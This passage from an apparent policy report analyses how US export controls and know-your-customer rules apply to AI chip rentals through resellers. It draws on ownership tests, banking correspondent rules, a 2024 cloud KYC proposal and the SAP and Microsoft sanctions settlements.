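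The rule did not cover a listed company's parent or sister company unless listed companies owned at least half of it. It also did not cover US companies, so it would not have restricted Aivres, the California server maker in several of the documented chains, whatever share of Aivres's parent Inspur owned.

The rule was in force for six weeks. On November 10, 2025, BIS suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) scheduled the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026. BIS estimated that a year without the rule would mean 245 fewer license applications, far fewer than the number of companies whose ownership exporters would have had to check.

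BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), published the day before the deadline, extended the rule's suspension through January 10, 2027 without giving a reason. On the same day, China's commerce ministry announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 US entities for another two months. The ministry said this carried out what the two countries had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching periods suggest that the rule's return depends at least as much on those talks as on its merits.

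In the meantime, Entity List restrictions again do not automatically cover a listed company's legally distinct foreign subsidiaries. When the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, it had to name each subsidiary it wanted to restrict, and the listing would not cover any formed later.

The Treasury's rule affects companies that rent out compute more directly than the Affiliates Rule does. Sanctions cover services, so a US cloud company can't rent any servers to a blocked company. The Affiliates Rule covers exports and transfers, so it would mainly affect companies that buy chips. A cloud company with listed shareholders could lose its supply of new servers in January, so server makers have a reason to collect ownership percentages now.

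### BIS's guidance on companies with a parent in China

BIS introduced the headquarters test on November 17, 2023, as a rule about chip sales, and the remote access rule now also applies it to large rentals. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the Biden administration, moved the test to another part of the regulations. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and exporters asked whether the headquarters test had lapsed with it.

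BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) stated that the license requirement still applied to every destination outside the United States, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company had never been exempt.

The legal position was unusually confused by then. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, note that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had examined BIS's announcement earlier in May and decided that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Morrison Foerster report that the November rule has since removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, and that it describes the headquarters requirement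 as still in force.

The May guidance allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide". The guidance also did not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent". For most companies, the headquarters and ultimate parent are obvious, but two parents may own a joint venture equally, or a company may split its senior managers between Shanghai and Singapore. Rosenbaum and Levitt advise exporters and resellers to investigate both corporate structure and headquarters. That is sensible, but each exporter or reseller must still choose its own criteria for the hard cases.

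### One company under three tests

Banks use a lower ownership threshold than OFAC or BIS. A 2016 rule from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency, requires US banks to identify every individual who owns 25% or more of a company customer, plus one individual who manages it. The rule doesn't apply to cloud companies, but a cloud company that wants a ready-made KYC form may well copy it.

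Suppose an AI company in Singapore wants the 512 Blackwell chips from the running example. Its founder, a Singaporean who runs the company from Singapore, owns 40%. A Singapore holding company owns the other 60%. Company A of Shenzhen owns 30% of the holding company, Company B of Beijing owns 20%, and two Singaporean investors own 30% and 20%. Companies A and B are both on the Entity List, and each has thousands of small shareholders.

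A form with a 25% ownership threshold would list only the founder. The two investors' economic shares are 18% (60% of 30%) and 12%. Company A also has 18%, so even a person who owned all of it would be below the threshold.

Under the Affiliates Rule's 50% test, the customer would be restricted even though the two listed companies, A and B, have a combined economic share of only 30%. Together they own half of the holding company, which makes it restricted, and the holding company owns more than half of the customer.

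Under the headquarters test, the customer seems to be Singaporean, because its parent is the Singapore holding company, which has no majority shareholder. This assumes that only a majority owner counts as a parent. If Company A could appoint most of the holding company's directors, BIS might well treat Company A as the ultimate parent.

The table shows what happens when the holding company's ownership changes. The investors buy or sell the difference.

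| Stakes in the holding company | Owner named on a 25% form | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30%, B 20%, both on the Entity List | Founder | Restricted | Singapore |
| A 30%, B 19%, both on the Entity List | Founder | Not restricted | Singapore |
| A 60%, B 20%, both on the Entity List | Founder | Restricted | China |
| A 60%, B 20%, neither on the Entity List | Founder | Not restricted | China |

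The 25% form is identical in all four cases. In the last two, Company A owns 36% of the customer, so a person would need to own about 69% of Company A to hold 25% of the customer through it. Lowering the threshold to 10% would add the investors in the first case but still leave out both Chinese companies, because the form covers only natural persons. An operator that collects the full ownership chart, including companies, can apply whichever test the law requires.

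Under the 50% test, a small change in ownership can remove a restriction. When Company B sells 1% of the holding company, the listed companies' economic share of the customer falls only from 30% to 29.4%, but the restriction no longer applies. BIS's red flag for minority stakes only partly addressed this because it required exporters to investigate rather than refuse the transaction.

The last row resembles the position of many Chinese AI developers' foreign subsidiaries. The parent is not on any list, so a sanctions check finds nothing, but a supplier needs a license to sell the subsidiary advanced chips or, above the threshold, to rent it such chips from outside the United States. By contrast, in the first row, a cloud firm that checks only the headquarters would find a Singaporean customer and might never notice that two listed companies own half of its parent.

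### What incorporation agents ask for

An operator can trace a company's owners only if somebody recorded their names correctly. Incorporation agents, the firms that set up companies for clients, are well placed to record them, and international standards prohibit forming companies with untraceable owners. To test whether agents follow those standards, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries (*Global Shell Games*).

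The researchers posed in emails as 21 fictitious customers who wanted a company without revealing who owned it. Some customers looked low-risk, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. In related work, *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) describes randomly assigning references to international law, penalties or norms of appropriate behavior, with a placebo version for comparison. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute differences in the replies to the emails' wording.

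Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. BYU News' *No ID needed to form shell company, study finds* describes the 48% as nearly half of all agents, which goes a little further than the data because many agents never replied.

For someone who wants a front company, the average matters less than the chance of finding one careless agent. If each reply has a 48% chance of lacking a proper request for identification, the chance that at least one of five replies lacks it is 96%. The chance that at least one of the five agents asks for no documents at all is 71%.

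Warning signs did not make agents more careful in the way the standards intend. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, report that mentioning terrorism or the US tax authority reduced both offers of anonymous companies and compliance. Hints of corruption lowered both the response rate and compliance, and an offer to pay extra lowered compliance. Mentioning international law had no significant effect. Offers and compliance apparently fell together because suspicious agents often ignored the email instead of asking for a passport, which left the customer free to try another agent.

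Allred and colleagues also found that agents in rich OECD countries complied less than those in developing countries, so a registration in London or Delaware is not good evidence that somebody checked the owner. Findley and colleagues argue in their book, also called *Global Shell Games*, that governments had adopted the required laws fairly quickly, but compliance depended on the firms selling the companies.

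*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) presents a later global experiment on how financial firms respond to risk and reward, in which researchers approached thousands of banks and other intermediaries. The results were also discouraging. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) that the firms continued to accept customers who might be at high risk of financial crime.

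The experiments show most directly that a compute customer can get a real company, with real papers, without revealing its owner to anyone. They are weaker evidence of how carefully compute sellers check their own customers. A request for a few servers from a cloud reseller is fairly similar to the researchers' emails, since the seller handles many such requests and never meets the buyer, but an order for thousands of chips is not, because lawyers and lenders may spend months on it. Some agents may also have asked for a passport after their first reply, before taking any money. The original emails were sent in 2011 and 2012, before most countries had ownership registers. Researchers could send similar requests to cloud resellers to measure directly how carefully they check small accounts.

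### Company registers as evidence

A company register normally lists the shareholders of record. A beneficial ownership register is supposed to name the people behind them, but a compute seller often can't access it.

In the European Union, access to company ownership registers narrowed and then partly reopened. A 2018 directive required member states to let the public see who owned companies. On November 22, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement because it interfered too seriously with owners' privacy. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries soon closed their registers to the public. Banks kept their access because anti-money-laundering law requires them to check their customers, a requirement that doesn't apply to cloud companies.

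A 2024 EU directive restored access to beneficial ownership registers for people with a "legitimate interest", and member states had until July 10, 2026 to put this into law. Journalists qualify, as do businesses that are about to enter a transaction and want to avoid any link with money laundering or related crimes. A cloud company could apply on that ground, but it may have trouble fitting the definition if its real concern is US export rules.

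Delaware and most other US states don't record who owns a company. From January 2024 the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their owners to a national register run by FinCEN, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, which removed most of the companies covered. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still had to report. The register was never public, though FinCEN could share entries with law enforcement and, with the customer's consent, with banks. The exemption made no practical difference to a cloud provider worried that a thief might rent servers through a new Delaware company, because cloud providers never had access to the register.

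Other countries' registers vary in how much the public can see. Anyone can search Britain's for free. In Singapore, anyone can buy a list of a company's directors and shareholders, as reporters did for Megaspeed, but only the authorities can see the separate register of the people who control companies.

Companies generally file their own entries in ownership registers, and officials have traditionally checked few of them. In November 2025, Britain began requiring directors and major owners to verify their identities. That makes it harder to register an invented person, but it doesn't show whether a real person holds the shares for someone else. A register entry is therefore most useful when it contradicts what the customer has said about its ownership.

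Entries also go out of date. A compute lease may run for five years, and the customer can change hands in the first month. An operator can deal with this by requiring notice of any change in ownership and searching the register again before it adds servers or renews the lease. The rules for banks may stay looser. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed to make permanent an exemption that lets banks open further accounts for a company without collecting its owners' details again each time. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) supports the change because the repetition annoys customers and adds little. That argument is sound for a company whose owners stay the same, but weaker for a compute customer that may be sold during a long lease.

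## Identifying the customers of a reseller

An operator can identify a reseller's ultimate owners without learning anything about the reseller's customers. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they routinely move money for the customers of other banks.

### Correspondent banking and nested accounts

Most banks can't make payments in every currency themselves. If a customer of a small Estonian bank wants to pay a supplier in dollars, the bank usually needs an account at a larger bank that can clear dollars in New York. The larger bank is called the correspondent and the smaller one the respondent. The respondent asks the correspondent to take the money from the respondent's account and forward it to the supplier's bank. The correspondent has a contract with the respondent but not with the customer.

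The respondent may also hold accounts for other banks, which are called nested accounts. A Moldovan bank that no American bank will serve could open an account with the Estonian bank and send its own customers' dollar payments through it. The New York bank deals only with the Estonian bank and may not know that the Moldovan bank is involved, let alone who that bank's customers are.

The roles match those in the running example fairly well, although the colocation landlord has no close counterpart in banking.

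| Role in banking | Role in the running example | Gets its business from |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondent bank | Cloud firm | Reseller |
| Respondent bank | Reseller | Consultancy |
| Nested bank | Consultancy | AI developer |
| Nested bank's customer | AI developer | – |

### The banking rules

Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, requires US banks to assess the foreign banks for which they hold accounts. Under the Treasury's rule, a US bank considers the foreign bank's business and record on money laundering, the supervision in its home country, and the activity expected in the account. For some riskier foreign banks, such as those with offshore licenses, the US bank must also find out whether other foreign banks use the account through them. If so, it must take reasonable steps to assess the risk this poses, which may include getting the other banks' names.

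The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, asks for much the same in its Recommendation 13. A correspondent should understand the respondent's business, assess its controls, get approval from senior management and agree which bank is responsible for what. FATF confirmed in 2016 guidance that the correspondent doesn't have to identify the respondent's customers one by one. At the time, it was worried that banks were closing correspondent accounts to avoid the risk of penalties. The number of active correspondent relationships fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to data from the payment network Swift.

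Recommendation 13 is stricter about "payable-through" accounts, which let the respondent's customers use the correspondent's account directly, for example by writing checks on it. The correspondent must be satisfied that the respondent has vetted those customers and can provide their details on request. Rented compute is closer to this arrangement than to ordinary correspondent banking, because a reseller's customers usually log in to the operator's machines themselves. By the banking standard, a cloud firm should at least be able to get the names of a reseller's customers on request.

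Recommendation 17 lets a bank rely on another firm's identity checks. The bank must get the identifying information immediately and be able to get copies of the documents without delay. It must also satisfy itself that an authority supervises the other firm's checks. The bank must still monitor the customer itself, and it remains responsible if the original check was bad. Most cloud resellers would fail the supervision condition because no authority inspects how they identify their customers.

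FATF's Recommendation 16 requires cross-border transfers above $1,000 or €1,000 to include the names and account numbers of the payer and the recipient, plus a further detail about the payer, such as an address. Every bank along the way must pass this information on. FATF revised the recommendation in June 2025, and countries have until the end of 2030 to put the changes into effect.

Some banks removed the real payer's name from payment messages, which left correspondent banks with little to check against a sanctions list. Lloyds forfeited $350 million in 2009 for removing details of Iranian and Sudanese customers so that US banks would not stop the payments. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking US sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, partly over similar omissions.

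### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired its Estonian branch in 2007 when it bought a Finnish bank. The branch had a profitable business serving people and companies from outside Estonia, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet states. In 2018 Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm Danske had hired to investigate, reported that about 15,000 of these customers had moved roughly €200 billion through the branch between 2007 and 2015, in about 9.5 million payments. That total covers all their payments, whether or not the money was criminal. The investigators first examined the 6,200 customers with the most warning signs and considered the vast majority of them suspicious.

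About $160 billion went through US banks, according to the US Justice Department. The branch's correspondent banks for dollar payments included JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and the US arm of Deutsche Bank. They could see the amount and date of each payment and the names of the payer and recipient. They could also see that one branch in Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, was sending close to $20 billion a year through New York, nearly as much as the country's annual economic output at the time. But they didn't have the customers' files, and many of the names belonged to shell companies.

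In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran Danske's trading business in the Baltic countries, warned the head office about one of these customers, a British partnership that had told the UK company register it was dormant while money passed through its account in Tallinn. A correspondent bank had the partnership's name and could have searched the same register, but it would have needed a reason to pick that name out of millions of payments.

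The correspondents did ask about the branch's controls, but Danske admitted in 2022 that it had given US banks false information about the branch's customers and how it monitored their transactions. Even Danske's head office could see little of what the branch did, which ran on a separate computer system and kept many documents in Estonian or Russian. But by February 2014 the head office knew from internal audits, regulators and Wilkinson that some of the customers were highly suspicious.

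JPMorgan stopped clearing dollars for the branch in 2013. This reduced JPMorgan's own risk but did not stop the payments, because the other two banks kept clearing them until 2015.

Danske pleaded guilty in December 2022 to conspiring to commit bank fraud, with the US banks as the victims. It agreed to forfeit about $2.06 billion, less a credit of roughly $850 million for related settlements in the United States and Denmark. Regulators still held one correspondent partly responsible. New York's financial regulator fined Deutsche Bank $150 million in 2020 for failing to monitor several clients that the bank considered high-risk, including the Estonian branch. In 2023 the Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank $186 million, again partly over Danske.

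A cloud firm that relies on a questionnaire about its reseller's controls could be deceived in the same way. It would have less to check the answers against than Deutsche Bank, which received a name with each payment.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The US Commerce Department proposed a similar system for cloud computing in January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). US providers of IaaS, and US companies that resell it, would have to run a written "customer identification program" and make sure that their foreign resellers ran one too. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider or reseller would collect:

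- the customer's name and address, and for a company the jurisdiction where it was formed
- the places from which the customer will use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25% of the company or have substantial control over it
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses that access or administer the account, with the date and time of each occasion.

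Commerce left out national identity numbers because it decided that verifying them would be too burdensome. The provider or reseller would check the other identifying information well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer and its beneficial owners were, and providers would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. Customers with only American owners would be exempt once the provider had established that the owners were American. A foreign thief could exploit this exemption by finding an American to pose as the owner of a new Delaware company.

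A provider would have to obtain each foreign reseller's written program and give it to Commerce within 10 days of a request. Every year, the provider would certify its own program and submit a form for each reseller's program, a list of its foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts whose holders it had not verified. Commerce could then assess the provider itself or request an audit.

If a provider received evidence that a foreign reseller was not running its program, or was not making a good-faith effort to prevent cyberattacks, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The Patriot Act gives a US bank 10 business days to cut off a foreign bank after the government notifies it that the foreign bank has ignored a subpoena. A thief with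 stolen model weights might finish using them before the 30 days were up.

Neither the provider nor Commerce would routinely receive the names of a foreign reseller's customers, except when a customer trained a large AI model that could assist in cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a reseller that knew of such a training run by a foreign customer would have 15 days to report it to the provider, which would have to report it to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The report would include the customer's name and an estimate of the number of operations in the training run. Commerce had not yet decided how large a model would have to be for this requirement to apply.

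The proposal was less clear about nested resellers. In one passage, Commerce describes a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account at a US provider. That would leave out the consultancy in the running example, which has its account with the reseller. The draft regulation doesn't specify who the account must be with, so it might cover the consultancy. Even if it does, the consultancy could argue that it sells advice and uses the servers itself.

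A reseller can also avoid these duties by not disclosing that it is one. Amazon believed that the accounts linked to Funnull, the company that rented out cloud addresses to scammers, had been opened by fraud. A provider wouldn't have known to ask the account holders for an identification program, so it would have had to catch them with its ordinary checks on direct customers.

### What became of the proposal

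Comments on the proposed rule closed on April 29, 2024. Gibson Dunn thought a final rule was likely within months, and Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected that complaints from industry and allies would not stop it. Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed but not final in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, written while the Senate was considering the Remote Access Security Act, describes the lack of a know-your-customer system as a gap.

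The proposal also lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. That order contained the instructions on foreign resellers' checks and AI training. Commerce could still try to reach resellers under Trump's January 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers, which mentions sub-lessees, but nobody is directly instructing it to do so.

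In its summary of the due diligence requirement in the November 2026 remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not list any data for resellers to collect or give a deadline for cutting off a reseller that fails to comply.

### Objections to the proposal

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The low figure assumes 25 affected providers with 100 new foreign accounts a year each, and the high one assumes 1,837 companies, including every US telecoms reseller, with 1,000 each. Neither case resembles a market in which a few providers have most of the customers. Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes' work per account, or about $39, is more useful. A provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million, and many of those accounts would bring in no revenue because the rule covered free trials.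 The cost per account would be trivial for a lease of 512 chips at $1.1 million a month. Commerce left out foreign resellers' costs because it had no figures on how many there were.

The definition of IaaS strengthened the cost objection. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing “Know Your Customer” and Reporting Requirements* (2024) points out that it included proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. Neither is much use for training an AI model. A rule written only to identify users of AI chips could leave out both services, but the proposed rule was also meant to stop hackers, who use them.

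The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that it had "grave concerns" about the effects on businesses and on users who value their privacy. The most intrusive record is probably the log of IP addresses, which could show when and where a customer's staff work. Commerce would have required providers to restrict access to these records. It also said that it had tried to make the proposal consistent with foreign privacy law, reasoning that the data was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. That reasoning is incomplete for the EU, where a company can rely on a legal duty to process personal data only if the duty comes from EU or member-state law. A German reseller would therefore need another justification for keeping the log.

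Foreign governments may also dislike sending information about their companies to Washington. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the reports could expose trade secrets and reinforce American dominance. Allison and Triolo think US officials could reply that the rules would at first affect only the few foreign companies able to train the most advanced models. That fairly describes the reports on AI training, but the identification requirement would have applied to every foreign customer. Allison and Triolo's suggestion is more promising. Under it, developers would report to their national governments, which would share selected information with each other, and cloud companies would only confirm that the report had been made.

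Some companies warned Commerce as early as 2021 that foreign customers would leave for providers outside the United States. The proposal applied to US providers but not to their foreign subsidiaries, so a customer might have avoided it by switching to the same provider's foreign subsidiary. The remote access rule has less of this problem because it applies to the chips, whoever owns the data center. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments are resisting the Remote Access Security Act, partly because it would give the US government broad new powers over a cross-border service.

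It is also unclear whether the checks would work. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, supports the proposal's aim but calls its measures ineffective. Other companies had told Commerce that hackers could get around identity checks. The experiments with incorporation agents suggest that this is true of a determined customer, who can buy a real company with a hidden owner. But Commerce also wanted the records for investigations. Foreign resellers might not keep any record of who their customers are, which would leave the police with nobody to ask. Even a customer who gives a false identity can leave a genuine payment record or IP address.

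*Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues that verifying users and reporting them to the government would close the gap that let Chinese companies use restricted chips undetected. The documented rentals support the case for reporting more than the case for verification, because most of the operators already knew who their users were, while the US government had no routine way to find out.

### Three ways to check a reseller's customers

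Suppose the cloud firm in the running example is American, the reseller and consultancy are British, and the developer is Chinese. The reseller could check its customers and keep their names, check them and pass the names to the cloud firm, or leave the cloud firm to check every user.

All of these can fail in the same way. Commerce's proposal defines a customer as whoever signs the contract, so the reseller could fully verify the consultancy, including its directors' passports, and never hear of the developer. Whoever does the checking also has to ask who the customer will run the machines for. The consultancy has promised not to tell, so the cloud firm would need to make disclosure a condition of the lease.

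**The reseller keeps the names.** The 2024 proposal would have required this for most customers. It costs the cloud firm little and keeps the reseller's customer list from a supplier that might want to sell to the same people directly. If each link is 90% reliable, as assumed earlier, the reseller has the developer's correct name in 81% of chains, but the cloud firm doesn't have the name until it asks the reseller.

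The cloud firm can audit the reseller's files. If 10 of a reseller's 200 files are bad and an auditor picks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad file is 66%. If only one file is bad, the chance falls to 10%. An audit is therefore a reasonable way to catch a careless reseller but a poor way to find one hidden user, especially if the consultancy's file looks complete.

Nobody can add up a customer's orders across resellers, either. If the developer rented 300 Blackwell chips through each of two resellers in the cloud firm's data center, each rental would be below the threshold in the remote access rule, but the two together would be well above it. Each reseller would know only about its own 300 chips, and the cloud firm could not connect the two rentals because it would not have the developer's name.

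When a reseller passes its customers' names to the cloud firm, the firm can notice that the same developer has rented chips twice, screen the developer against sanctions lists, and compare its stated location with the addresses of the people logging in. Microsoft already collects the legal name and address of each customer its resellers bring, so the method can work on a large scale. The cloud firm still depends on what others tell it, and it gets the right name in 73% of chains.

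The reseller has a good commercial reason to resist naming its customer to the cloud firm. It has spent money finding the customer, and the cloud firm could use the name to offer a lower price. A contract can restrict the names to compliance staff, though the reseller would find it hard to prove a breach. The customer would also have to accept its details going to another company, perhaps in another country.

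**The cloud firm checks every user itself.** The developer sends its documents straight to the cloud firm, which raises the chance of getting the right name to 90% on the same assumption. The developer wouldn't have to reveal its identity to the reseller. A $10,000 check would cost the cloud firm less than 1% of the first month's rent for 512 chips. Checking a reseller's 5,000 small customers at $39 each would cost $195,000, and if the reseller also ran its own checks, both firms would be paying to check the same customers.

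The cloud firm can only check the users it knows about. With ordinary cloud accounts, it can refuse to create a login until it has verified the user. On a bare-metal lease, the lessee creates the logins, so the cloud firm would need to route all access through its own gateway or trust the lessee's list. If the customer is a consultancy whose own engineers train the model and send it to the developer, every user will pass the identity check, but the check won't reveal the developer.

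| Design | Cloud firm's record of the developer | Can it add up orders placed through different resellers? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller keeps the names | None until it asks | No | Depends on the reseller's honesty and on audits |
| Reseller passes the names up | Right in 73% of chains | Yes, if the names match | Commercial resistance; repeats errors from below |
| Cloud firm checks every user | Right in 90% of chains | Yes | Expensive for small accounts; the lessee controls bare-metal logins |

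The percentages are illustrative, and they assume that the consultancy behaves like any other link. If it is determined to hide the developer, it will give the reseller a false name under the first two designs. A direct check makes that harder because somebody has to pose as the user, answer the cloud firm's questions and log in from a plausible place. For large bare-metal leases, a direct check is probably worth the money. For small cloud accounts, passing the names up gives the cloud firm most of the benefit at a much lower cost. These accounts matter because one or two servers are enough to run a stolen model.

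### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

Banks can attach a name to each payment because they share message formats. The current international standard has a field for the "ultimate debtor", a party on whose behalf someone else is paying. By contrast, when an engineer starts a training run, the server checks a password or cryptographic key that the account holder issued, and the job includes no legal name. Microsoft has its own form for resellers' customers, but there is no common format that a consultancy, a reseller and a cloud firm could use to pass along the developer's name. Cloud companies could agree on one and include the Legal Entity Identifier for customers that have it. Recording the name once per lease would work better than recording it for every job, since a large cluster may run thousands of jobs a day for the same user.

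A correspondent bank can also ask which authority supervises a respondent bank and look up the respondent's past penalties. A respondent that lies risks losing its license. A cloud reseller, by contrast, usually needs no license and can close and reopen under a new name, so a cloud firm has less reason to trust a reseller's checks than a bank has to trust another bank's.

A cloud firm has one advantage over a correspondent bank, which handles millions of payments and has little time to examine any of them before the money moves on. A large compute lease lasts for months or years, and the cloud firm keeps control of the machines. It can still ask who the user is in the second month, and suspend the servers if the reseller won't answer.

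## Relying on contracts and signed declarations

A cloud firm that can't see who uses its servers depends largely on the lease its reseller signed at the start. It can demand the user's name and suspend the servers only if the lease gives it those rights.

### What a seller can ask for

An end-user certificate is a signed statement of who will use a product, where and for what. Arms exporters have relied on such certificates for decades. For AI chips, BIS suggested in May 2025 that the certificate include the installation address, the headquarters of the ultimate parent companies of the customer and the end user, and the signer's name, title and contact details. A customer that rents out compute would also attest that it isn't giving companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to advanced chips for training AI models.

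A certificate gives the seller facts to check. The installation address may be a law office, or the phone number may belong to the wrong country. BIS also treats a customer's refusal to sign as a possible red flag. But the seller still has to trust that the named user is the last party in the chain. BIS's attestation for cloud companies covers only training, so a company could sign it truthfully while a Chinese customer ran finished models on thousands of its chips. The November 2026 remote access rule covers both training and running models, and sellers who copied the 2025 wording should update it.

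The wording of a declaration affects how much a reseller must check before it can honestly sign. A reseller that has never asked its customers anything can honestly sign "we are not aware of any Chinese user", but to sign "we have identified the employer of everyone who will log in, and list them below", it must first find out who each user works for.

A ban on sub-leasing, or a requirement to ask the seller first, reveals honest sub-tenants to the seller but does little to reveal dishonest ones on bare-metal servers. Either clause can also miss a lessee whose own engineers do the work for somebody else, so a better clause would forbid use "by or for" anyone the lessee hasn't named. A complete ban may also lead a company with spare capacity to sub-let it secretly, because it has no permitted way to do so.

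A flow-down clause obliges the customer to put the same terms in its contracts with its own customers, who must do the same in theirs. BIS suggests one for US export rules. If everyone complies, an investigator can follow the contracts from one party to the next, and no party can plausibly claim not to have known the rules. But if one party leaves the clause out, those after it are not obliged to include it, and the seller won't normally see the later contracts. The seller may also be unable to enforce them, because it didn't sign them. Under English law, however, the reseller's contract with the British consultancy in the running example could name the cloud firm and give it the right to sue the consultancy directly.

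Audit rights let the seller inspect a customer's records or premises. Morrison Foerster advises cloud companies and data center operators to include these rights in contracts where they can, along with a duty to cooperate with government end-use checks. An audit can reveal missing contracts or unexplained payments, but the auditor has to trust that the records are complete and the premises are as they appear.

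The US smuggling case over Super Micro servers shows how badly trust in signed declarations can fail. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the defendants and the company's executives prepared false documents naming it as the end user to get the orders through the manufacturer's internal approval. KEYT, a California television station, reports that the manufacturer sent auditors and that the defendants allegedly used non-working replicas of the servers to deceive them. One defendant, a contractor, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

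A cloud firm has the servers in its own racks, so it doesn't have to worry about replicas. It needs to see the consultancy's contracts, bank records and list of logins, and a right to audit only the reseller won't give it access to those.

Rights to suspend or terminate give the customer a reason to answer questions, though they don't reveal anything directly. They are more useful to a lessor, who can switch off the servers, than to a hardware seller. The lessor still has to be willing to lose the rent and to trust its own judgment about when to act. If the contract permits suspension only after a proven breach, the lessor may need to prove who the user is before it can stop them, so the contract should also permit suspension when the customer doesn't answer a question.

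### SAP and Microsoft

Two US settlements show the risk of a technology company relying on its resellers to know the customer. In April 2021 SAP, a German business-software company, agreed to pay more than $8 million over software and cloud services that reached Iran. Its partners in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia had sold to what SAP called "pass-through entities", companies that passed the software on to Iranian users. OFAC (2021) counted 190 apparent violations between 2013 and 2018, worth about $3.7 million.

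The U.S. Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products* reports that SAP and its partners released software, upgrades or patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. Most went to 14 companies that the partners knew were Iranian-controlled fronts. About 2,360 people in Iran also used cloud services from companies that SAP had acquired.

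SAP didn't record where its users were, though it could have. Its internal audits in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014 found that it wasn't screening the IP addresses of people downloading its software. The contractor that delivered the downloads could screen addresses years before SAP adopted the practice in 2015. According to OFAC, some partners advertised their Iranian business on their websites, and whistleblowers told SAP about Iranian front companies. Some SAP managers already knew, and SAP staff once traveled to Iran to secure sales.

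SAP gave up $5.14 million in gains to the Justice Department. It also paid the Commerce Department $3.29 million, according to European Sanctions' *German software company to pay $8m over unlawful Iran exports* (2021). OFAC counted these payments toward its own $2.1 million settlement, so that settlement did not add to the total. SAP had reported itself, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it. It spent more than $27 million on compliance improvements, over three times what it paid the government. It blocked downloads from Iran, dropped partners that sold to Iranian companies and had an outside auditor review partners' proposed sales. It also had to send BIS audit reports for three years.

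Microsoft's April 2023 settlement mostly concerned Russia and Crimea. Between 2012 and 2019, the company sold or activated software, or provided related services, for blocked companies and for users in sanctioned places, including Cuba, Iran and Syria. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations worth $12.1 million. In Russia, Microsoft's staff helped find customers and negotiate bulk agreements, but Microsoft billed a reseller, which signed the supply contract and collected the money. In some sales programs, the distributors and resellers didn't give Microsoft complete or accurate information about the final customers, and Microsoft didn't get it any other way.

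Even when Microsoft had a name, its screening could miss a match. It didn't combine the addresses, tax numbers and names in Microsoft's different databases. It also missed some names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, as well as companies that were blocked only because of who owned them. After the screening rejected a subsidiary of a sanctioned construction company, some employees in Russia placed its orders under a pseudonym. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) describes a similar method, in which employees ordered licenses for a restricted Russian state institution in the names of parties that weren't on the Entity List.

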